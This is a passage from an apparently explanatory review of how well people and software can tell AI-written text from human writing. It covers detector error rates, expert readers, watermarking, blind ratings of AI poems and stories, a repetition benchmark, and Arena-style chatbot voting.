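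In admissions, Isley and colleagues found that by 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants gained the most. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI essay lowered an applicant's estimated chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after adjustment for the rest of the application. The officers seem to have marked down essays they suspected were AI-written. GPTZero classed about a third of the essays they suspected in the experiment as human, so this informal penalty probably reaches some applicants who wrote their own.

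### Practised readers

One remedy is to use readers who are better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five freelancers to label 60 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same headlines. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, labeled the articles almost perfectly.

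The researchers then recruited four more people who often wrote with language models, and all four did well on the same articles. The five practised readers caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, which gives a d′ above 3. They then judged 240 more articles, some by other models. Their majority verdict was wrong on 1 of the 300 articles, an AI article they took for human.

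This is compatible with all the studies in which average raters are near chance, because few people in an ordinary sample write with a chatbot every day. The unpractised readers also relied on bad cues. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and they expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when it made fewer. The practised readers knew which words the models overused and recognised formulaic structures such as the vaguely optimistic ending. They had learned this at work, without feedback from the experimenters. The information needed to identify these articles was in the text, so the average reader's failure was a readout failure.

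Voting explains much of the panel's near-perfect record. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. Individually, the readers were less dependable. One failed to flag 25 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro. Another was accurate on GPT-4o but wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles as AI-generated in the round that featured Anthropic's Claude. A university that relied on a single experienced lecturer would have no other readers to catch the kinds of mistakes that lecturer tends to make.

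Student work is also harder to judge than magazine articles, because professional editors make human articles more alike, while students differ widely in skill and many write in a second language. The panel made no false accusations across 150 human articles, but its true rate of false accusations could still be about 2%, which would be far too high for disciplinary use. At the study's rate of $2 per reader per text, a panel of five would cost $100,000 for 10,000 essays.

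### How detectors learn

Detection software is much cheaper. It gives each text a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Most current detectors are classifiers that learn to score texts from labelled examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built a typical one in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on 3,164 human abstracts and an AI rewrite of each until its scores separated the two groups. They then ran the detector on other human abstracts and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them.

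According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero relies on how well a language model can predict the words in a text and how much that predictability varies from one part to another. Human prose tends to be less predictable and to vary more.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The measure covers every possible threshold, including ones that would accuse a large share of honest writers, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts. MAGE had the second-highest AUROC, at 0.913, yet caught only 4.2% of AI texts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human ones. Fast-DetectGPT had a lower AUROC of 0.861 but caught 59%. Later tests also tend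 not to reproduce published figures. Fast-DetectGPT's creators reported an AUROC of 0.989, and three later groups got 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46.

### Four detectors and the policy cap

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and an older free one based on RoBERTa. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table shows each detector's error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with ranges covering the four language models.

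| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector misses almost no AI text only because it calls nearly everything AI.

On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of human texts as AI in any genre and caught most AI texts. GPTZero missed considerably more AI texts, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Editing made a bigger difference than short length. When Jabarian and Imas altered the AI passages to read more like human prose, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low.

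Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution should first set a policy cap, the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors still catch. This is better than comparing the detectors' raw scores, because a score of 0.7 means different things in different products. Setting a cap also forces the institution to state how many false accusations it would accept. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text.

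However, the cap's reliability depends on the human texts used to set it. Half of the human passages in this study were extracts from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to verify a rate that low. Even with zero errors, the true rate could still be nearly 0.2%.

### Tests from 2026

Independent tests this year mostly confirm that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. In a smaller check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero also classified all 200 human texts correctly. In the largest sample, Nakajima and Mizuno's, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts.

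The applications that Isley and colleagues studied are closer to student work. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and it was no more likely to wrongly flag international applicants than domestic ones. In a well-known 2023 study, by contrast, Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61%, as Topaz and Bahl recount. Some current products seem to have overcome that bias against non-native speakers, but a student's university may not use one of them. The British higher-education think tank HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* still finds that false positive rates vary widely between tools and are worst for people who learned English later. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by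 AI and Humans* (2026) reports that two popular checkers, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, gave scores that differed by 26 percentage points on average for the same class's submissions.

Detectors miss AI text much more often than they wrongly flag human text, and how often they miss it depends on how the text was produced. All three detectors that Epoch AI tested caught 99% or more of the passages that models wrote from a short, plain request. When the models wrote in a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. When language models rewrote existing abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model did the rewriting.

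The worst figure was for Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in 2026. Results from Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors help explain why. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. There was a similar drop, to 27%, with OpenAI's GPT-5. Both new models had vocabularies that differed unusually sharply from their predecessors'. Most new releases did not cause such a drop, so a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works.

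Retraining helps, but it involves a trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human work. When the researchers ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. On 30 September 2026, shortly after the researchers finished their tests, Pangram withdrew the version they had used, so their error rates for it describe a product that is no longer sold.

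Detectors also have trouble with the most common use of AI, improving a draft that a person wrote. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Google's Gemini refine 642 published abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38% of the older abstracts and 49% of the newer ones after refinement, and Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. The paper presents this as a danger to students who follow the rules, but its instructions to Gemini went beyond correcting grammar, and many universities would not allow such a rewrite. A flag on one of these texts is arguably correct, since Gemini chose much of the wording. But the score doesn't show who did the thinking, which matters more than the wording in a chemistry or history course.

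People who want to evade detectors often can, as Karr and colleagues also found, so a clean result does not prove that a student wrote the text.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Some researchers think that detectors must eventually fail. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on any detector's AUROC in terms of TV, the total variation distance between human and AI text:

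AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the rule that a judge's hit rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting a detector's hit rate against its false positive rate as its threshold changes traces a curve across a square with sides of length 1, and the area under the curve is the detector's AUROC. The highest curve possible under this rule starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top, and stays there. The area above it is a right triangle in the upper left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the square's area of 1 gives the formula.

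If TV is 0.2, AUROC cannot exceed 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected language models to keep getting closer to human writing, which would move TV towards zero and every detector's performance towards that of random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to a single sample, and that detection becomes possible again with several samples from one source. This is correct, but universities can seldom use it. In the first section's typo example, where the TV was 0.2, it took twenty answers to reach 88% accuracy. A lecturer rarely has twenty pieces by one student, and a student who uses AI for only some assignments is not a single source.

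The theorems don't determine how large TV is for real essays. Detector tests give a lower bound, because TV is at least the hit rate minus the false positive rate. For Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages, that difference is close to 1, so the theoretical limit doesn't prevent reliable detection. For Gemini's imitations of scientific authors, Pangram's hit rate was 52%, so TV must be about 0.5 or more. Pangram may have missed the rest because the texts contain too little information to tell them from human work, or because Pangram doesn't use all the information they contain. For now, Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling seems to be well above how most detectors perform on most texts.

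### How many accusations would be wrong

Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, a large share of its accusations can be false if few students used AI. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays and a detector catches 95% of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the 9,000 human essays, 45 of its 995 flags are wrong. With a false positive rate of 5%, 450 of 1,400 flags are wrong. The table also shows the calculation for a university where AI wrote only 1% of the essays.

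| Essays by AI | False positive rate | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 950 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

The true share of AI essays is hard to determine because it depends on what counts as AI writing. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into what they submitted, up from 3% in 2024.

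The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and a chance of under 1% at Pangram's rate of one in 5,000. Errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a student's essays may well flag the next. The accusations would then fall on fewer students, who would look like repeat offenders.

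Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 223,500 false flags on the 22.35 million essays that American first-year students write, according to an estimate cited in CUNY's *Reflective Practice*. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, aims to keep its rate below 1% and does not report AI scores under 20%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. The company describes a score as the start of a conversation between teacher and student.

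Creo and Ranganath point out that such a conversation is difficult when the teacher has only a number. A teacher who reads "95% AI" can't say what is wrong with the essay or defend the charge at a hearing. Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, marks the passages it uses as evidence and gives a reason for each. These reasons let a teacher check the verdict, although a fluent explanation could make a mistaken verdict more persuasive.

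Some institutions already act on detector scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track with Pangram and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the track's submissions. Given Pangram's record, probably few or none of the rejected papers were free of AI text. The harder cases would be papers in which researchers let a model write up their own ideas.

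### Watermarks and provenance records

A detector has to infer where a text came from. AI companies could make this easier by marking text as their systems produce it. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the model uses a secret rule to divide its vocabulary in two before it picks each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured words by chance, and would use 130 or more in less than one in 50,000 texts.

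Watermarking has a big advantage over classifiers, because its false positive rate can be calculated and hardly depends on how a student writes. But it needs the cooperation of the company that makes the model, as Russell and colleagues note. One company's watermark can't identify text from another company's model, or from a model that people run on their own computers.

A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that shows which program made the file and when. Such records suit photographs and recordings better than essays because they are attached to the file, not to its wording. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, but exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. The exemption is sensible for spell-checkers, but it relies on the distinction between editing and generating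 text, which is where detectors and university rules already have the most trouble.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a particular model produced the words. Schnell lists four steps between suspicion and a finding of misconduct, and the watermark would settle the second. It would not show who used the model or whether the course allowed it.

### Watching the student work

The more radical answer is to stop inferring authorship from the finished text. Scarfe and colleagues call supervision a simple and easy remedy for AI misconduct in exams, and some universities have moved towards supervised exams. Princeton held 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite. The public policy programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing the study's results.

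Supervision also has drawbacks. Universities moved exams online partly to save money and rooms, and partly to help students with mental health conditions or outside responsibilities. Supervised exams may also partly measure how well students handle stress. In one study that Topaz and Bahl discuss, average marks were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when students were monitored by webcam. Less cheating probably explains the drop, but stress may have contributed. At Brown, 27 of the 86 students dropped the course or skipped the final after the professor announced that it would take place in person. Supervised exams also can't replace projects that take weeks of research.

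For longer work, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the student's explanation of the work. A revision history shows how the text was entered, but not where the ideas came from. An explanation can test that, since a student who understands the work should be able to answer questions about it. The traditional objection to oral exams is that they take too much staff time.

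*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a system in which an AI examiner questions each student in a programming class about the code they submitted. It scores understanding separately from authorship. A student who defends a design choice badly, but with details that only someone who worked on the code would know, gets a low mark for understanding but is still judged the likely author. One student could not explain a command that ends a loop in their script, insisted that the loop kept running, and then asked for a different question because they had not written that line. Staff see any doubts about authorship that the system reports, but these do not affect the grade.

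That separation protects nervous students from losing marks because a detector flagged their work. It also means that a student who had AI write the program and then studied it carefully could do well on the exam. The exam measures the right thing if the course is meant to teach students to understand programs, but not if it is meant to teach them to write programs unaided.

Other teachers allow AI and mark what the student does with it. *Participatory Co-Design and Evaluation of a Novel Approach* reports on a trial of such coursework, in which some students could use AI for the entire assignment. They found that its output needed a lot of correction, especially in the commentary reflecting on their own work. Marking was slow at first because staff had to assess the AI's contribution as well as the student's, and they still struggled to tell the two apart.

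## Poems and stories judged without knowing the author

Studies of creative writing rely entirely on readers' ratings because a poem, unlike an essay on a factual subject, has no correct answer to check it against. If the ratings depend on who the readers are, or on what they believe about the author, researchers have no outside standard for deciding which ratings are right.

The best-known of these studies is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, which is reliably worse than guessing over more than 16,000 judgments. "Indistinguishable" therefore isn't quite right, because readers did respond to a difference between the poems but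 tended to mistake the AI's poems for human ones.

In a second experiment, which Dataconomy describes, 696 new readers rated poems for qualities such as beauty and emotional impact. Porter and Machery told some readers that a person had written the poems, others that an AI had, and the rest nothing about the author. Readers who believed that an AI had written a poem gave it lower ratings. Those told nothing about the author often rated the AI's poems higher than the poets', including for rhythm and beauty. Porter suggested that the average reader prefers poems that are easier to understand than those of T. S. Eliot, one of the poets in the experiment.

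Results also depend on how researchers choose the AI poems. In earlier experiments by Köbis and Mossink, readers could not tell AI poems from human ones when a person had picked the best AI poems, but they could when the AI poems were chosen at random. Porter and Machery used the first poems ChatGPT produced, so their result is better evidence of what the model usually writes.

### Six short stories

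In a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University made a similar comparison with short stories. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told every reader whether a person or an AI had written the story, but sometimes lied. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories were rated 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The AI stories' ratings were about 3% higher when readers believed a person had written them.

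Another 905 people each read two stories on the same theme and tried to pick the one written by a human. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The study's preprint, *Bot or not*, describes this as no better than chance, as does The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). That description fits the 52%, but if about half of the 905 readers took part in each experiment, 40% is more than four standard errors below chance. Like the readers of the poems, most people in that experiment saw some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. People with more experience of AI systems did better, as did the practised readers of AI articles, but familiarity with fiction did not help.

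The large sample makes the ratings of these six stories precise, but it is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT's stories are better in general. There were only three stories on each side, so one dull human story could account for much of a 6% gap. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a far larger pool, and their results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for AI fiction. They wrote 100 prompts for an entertaining short story and gave each one to a student and to ChatGPT. When 380 people read stories from this pool, ChatGPT's drew them less deeply into the world of the story and were no more novel or entertaining than the students'.

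### Separating the text from the label

Many experiments have changed only the stated author. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave readers the same human-written stories but told some of them that an AI had written the stories. Those readers were less likely to become absorbed. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people rated poems and stories by ChatGPT that were labeled as written by a human or by an AI. The AI label lowered ratings for both poetry and prose, and for stories about robots and aliens as well as people. The researchers tried to reduce the bias but found it difficult, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

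An experiment like this measures the effect of the label but can't show which author writes better. With honest labels, every AI story carries the AI label, so researchers can't separate readers' reactions to the story from their reactions to the label. Sears and Weisberg avoided both problems with a crossed design, which combines each real author with each stated author. The average ratings in this example are invented and are out of 7.

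| Who really wrote it | Readers told "a person" | Readers told "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| An AI | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Within each column, where the label is the same, the AI's stories score 0.4 higher. Within each row, where the text is the same, the AI label lowers the score by 0.4. Readers liked the AI's stories better but marked stories down when told that an AI wrote them. If all the labels had been honest, the researchers would have had only the top left and bottom right cells. Both are 4.6, so they would have concluded that readers had no preference.

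The design can also reveal an interaction. If the bottom right cell were 4.2, the AI label would lower the scores of the AI's stories by 0.8 but those of the human stories by only 0.4. This might happen if the label made readers look for faults that only the AI's stories had.

Sears and Weisberg's results resemble those in the table. The AI's stories had the advantage, and readers gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI, regardless of who had written them. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier crossed experiment in which the label also lowered ratings for both kinds of story, but ChatGPT's stories were not quite as good as the human ones. The penalty for the label is therefore much better established than any advantage in the text, which varies with the stories researchers use.

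Readers who see no labels still guess who wrote each text, and the Swedish clinicians in the first section overwhelmingly preferred whichever reply they took for the expert's. This could in principle explain why AI writing does well in blind tests where readers often mistake it for human work, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. Readers who guess correctly in 40% of pairs take the AI's story for the human one in the other 60%. If a guess affects ratings as much as a label does, the AI gains the difference between 60% and 40%, or 20% of the label effect. In the invented example that is 0.08 points, much less than the 0.4 that the AI's stories gained from their text. At the 46.6% accuracy of Porter and Machery's readers, the gain would be only about 7% of the label effect.

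Lower ratings for work labeled as AI are also hard to interpret. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story with a human or an AI label. The AI label lowered their assessments but did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish the story. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect an opinion about AI that has little effect on how much people want to read on. Other experiments suggest that the label changes the reading itself. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes one in which people read identical metaphors attributed to either a "famous 20th-century poet" or a computer program. They found the metaphors attributed to the poet more meaningful, understood them faster and interpreted them more richly.

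Rating a text higher because it is labeled as human work is a prejudice only if the rating is supposed to describe the text alone, as it usually is in studies of writing quality. A reader who wants to know how somebody coped with grief has a good reason to care whether the writer ever grieved, and can't tell that from the words alone. Il Foglio therefore seems too quick to conclude that the preference for human authors is an aesthetic prejudice.

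### Readers with training

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, tested whether trained readers have the same preferences as general readers. Writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and AI models wrote short passages in the styles of well-known authors. Readers compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

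The table shows the results for models that worked from a prompt. An odds ratio below 1 favours the human writers and one above 1 favours the AI. Agreement is given as κ (kappa), which is 0 when readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Readers | Question | Odds ratio for the AI | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 0.58 |
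| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | 0.08 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. General readers chose the AI's passage as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, but their odds ratio of 1.82 would mean 65% if read as ordinary odds. The ratio apparently divides the odds that an AI passage wins by the odds that a human one does, which squares the ordinary odds. If so, general readers picked the AI's passage about 57% of the time and MFA-trained readers about 27% of the time. The trained readers would then have preferred human writing by closer to three to one than the eight to one the paper reports.

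The researchers next fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. The trained readers' preferences then reversed in favour of the AI, strongly for style (an odds ratio of about 8) and more modestly for quality (about 1.9). General readers' preferences also shifted towards the AI.

### Better perception or different taste

The first set of results may mean that trained readers notice flaws that other people miss, or that writing programmes teach a particular taste and the public has a different one that is just as good. The figures on agreement only partly help to decide between these interpretations. Trained readers agreed with one another far more, which shows that they were responding to something in the passages, but people who took the same kind of course would agree even if it had taught them only a shared fashion. General readers may disagree with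 one another simply because their tastes vary, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected.

The question about style is more useful because it is closer to a question of fact. A passage can resemble an author's work whether or not anyone enjoys it. Trained readers agreed fairly well on which passage was the better imitation, while general readers as a group had no significant preference. Trained readers seem to perceive style better, or at least to know the authors better. General readers did have a preference on quality, and nothing in the data shows that it was mistaken. If Porter is right that most people like poems they can understand easily, the public and the critics may see the same simplicity and value it differently.

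The reversal after fine-tuning shows that the trained readers did not simply favour human writing. The fine-tuned model may have written better, or readers may have stopped marking its work down because they no longer recognised it as AI. Fine-tuning also made the passages much harder for detection software to flag, which fits either explanation, since clichés both weaken writing and reveal its source. An experiment that showed trained readers human and AI passages, each labelled sometimes as human and sometimes as AI, could separate the two explanations. If the readers' preference came mainly from recognising the source, a false human label should make them rate much of the prompted AI's work higher.

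### What one story at a time cannot show

A reader who sees a single story can't know whether the model would write almost the same one for the next person. If a model wrote one good story a hundred times, and a hundred people each rated one copy, its average rating would be as high as an author's for a hundred different good stories. A publisher or a regular reader of fiction would soon notice the repetition.

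Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, who ran the three-party Turing tests, as saying that AI models learn to become a sort of average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone. If so, the qualities that help AI stories win blind comparisons may also make them alike. In 2024, Nina Beguš of UC Berkeley compared hundreds of human stories with stories by popular AI systems. The Independent reported that the AI systems produced slight variations on the same story, with no references to any particular place or culture, while the human stories varied much more.

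The narrowing also shows up in larger collections of text. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing assistants make people's prose more uniform in complexity and weaken the traces of individual authors. Gude and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions use less varied vocabulary and sentence structure than the generation before them. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, point out that neither group gave a model the same task repeatedly, which would directly test whether it repeats itself.

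The benchmark uses 19,928 answers from 18 models, with up to ten answers from each model to each of 112 tasks. The tasks were emails, social media posts, essays and workplace chat, so the results apply to fiction only by analogy. The benchmark scores four habits that readers associate with "slop", as stiff, repetitive AI prose is commonly called: excessive length, repeated openings, paragraphs of uniform length, and stock phrases and punctuation such as the long dash. Only the score for repeated openings compares a model's answers with one another.

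The researchers find the most common first five words among a model's ten answers to a task and calculate the share of answers that begin with them. That share is 10% even if all ten openings differ, so they rescale it so that 10% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 100. If four of the ten answers open alike, the score is 100 × (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 33. The median model scored 48.7, which means that about 54% of its answers to a task shared an opening, on average. Mistral Large scored 91.2, which corresponds to about 92%.

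Many of the repeated email openings were greetings such as "hi carol thanks for reaching", where repetition is reasonable. Removing greetings and headings lowered every score, but Mistral Large still scored 90.0. A more serious limitation is that there are no human answers to the same tasks. Ten people writing to Carol would also repeat one another to some extent, and unless we know how much, we can't conclude from these scores that models are more repetitive than people.

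In the researchers' vocabulary test, every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every domain, although the researchers had expected sloppy models to use a narrow range of words. Part of the gap may come from the short messages in some of the human collections. Varied vocabulary within a text is therefore a poor guide to how similar a model's texts are to each other. Mistral Large, for example, was in the middle of the group for vocabulary but repeated openings far more than any other model.

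Combining the four scores into one ranking worked less well. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest slop score and Mistral Large the highest, but the order of the others depended heavily on the weight given to each habit. None of 500 random sets of weights reproduced the full published order.

Roongta and colleagues compared this ranking with votes from visitors to a website, who saw two answers to the same task without the models' names and picked the sloppier one or marked both. The correlation between the votes and the scores was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.37, which is too wide to support the scores or count against them. Each model appeared in only 142 to 181 comparisons, and when the researchers simulated voting on 18 equally sloppy models, the ratings varied nearly as much as the real ones. The voters were unpaid, unscreened volunteers, and none of the texts they compared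 was written by a person.

The voters also saw only one answer from each model at a time, so they could not notice that a model opened nine out of ten answers the same way. Repeated openings separated the models more than any other habit on the benchmark, so even a much larger vote of this kind could disagree with the scores. To judge sameness, voters would have to see several answers from each model together.

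## Public votes between anonymous chatbots

The largest blind comparisons of AI output include no human work. On public websites called arenas, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots, and the sites use the votes to rank the models. Voters don't have to tell a machine from a person, so an arena relies only on quality discrimination, the ability to tell which answer is better. This is easy when one answer is plainly useless, but when both look competent, voters have to choose based on smaller differences, which may have little to do with quality.

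The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two randomly assigned models side by side, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. One strength of this design is that the voter wrote the prompt and so knows best what they wanted from it. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and wrong answers can then be hard for them to notice.

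### From votes to ratings

A model's simple win rate depends on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the strength of opponents into account, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It gives every model one rating, R, and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

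P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at two to one, the odds multiply, so A should beat C at four to one. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

The table converts leads into win rates. The last column gives the number of direct votes, excluding ties, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 5% significance level.

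| Rating lead | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | about 100 |
| 50 points | 57% | about 380 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |

Ranking models takes many more votes as the gaps between them shrink, because a lead one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many votes to detect. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's rating has a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points on either side, so the order of new models a few points apart is largely luck.

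More votes shrink that interval, but they can't correct a tendency that voters share. With millions of votes, an arena could rank models very precisely on something other than the quality of their answers.

### Do voters check the facts?

Most voters seem to read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena, held online and at an AI conference, that counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the organisers' checks. The organisers also included pairs with one off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. But an off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a false date.

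*Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, had three experts judge a sample of 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting, so voters were responding to something the experts also noticed. But the study treats votes as preferences rather than judgments of correctness, and an expert and a voter can prefer the same wrong answer.

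The most direct evidence comes from a small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). In a sample of 50, most questions were requests for recommendations, emotional support or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to show how often voters miss errors, but it suggests that catching one depends heavily on what the voter already knows.

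If few voters check facts, two models could look practically tied even when one makes three times as many factual errors. As a rough example, suppose model A answers 95% of factual questions correctly and model B 85%, their mistakes are independent, and voters have no other reason to prefer either. If every voter checked the facts, A would win 55% of votes, a lead of about 35 rating points. If one voter in five checked and the rest chose at random, A would win 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points. Detecting A's advantage would then take about 19,600 votes instead of 780.

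Even a ranking that ordered models perfectly by accuracy would be a poor guide to whether a single answer is accurate. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* used an AI model to score the accuracy of answers from two Arena data releases. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was among answers from the same model.

### Adjusting for style

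If voters seldom check facts, the appearance of an answer could decide many votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control, which adjusts ratings for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here β is a model's rating on the log-odds scale. Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, in standard deviations, and each γ is that feature's weight, which the software estimates from the votes. If A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text than B's and the weight of bold is 0.10, the formula attributes 0.10 of A's log-odds to the bold text and the rest to the models. The adjusted rating estimates how a model would do against an opponent that formatted its answers the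 same way.

The most detailed test of this method uses Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which one model won, covering 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary in the text on screen when each user voted.

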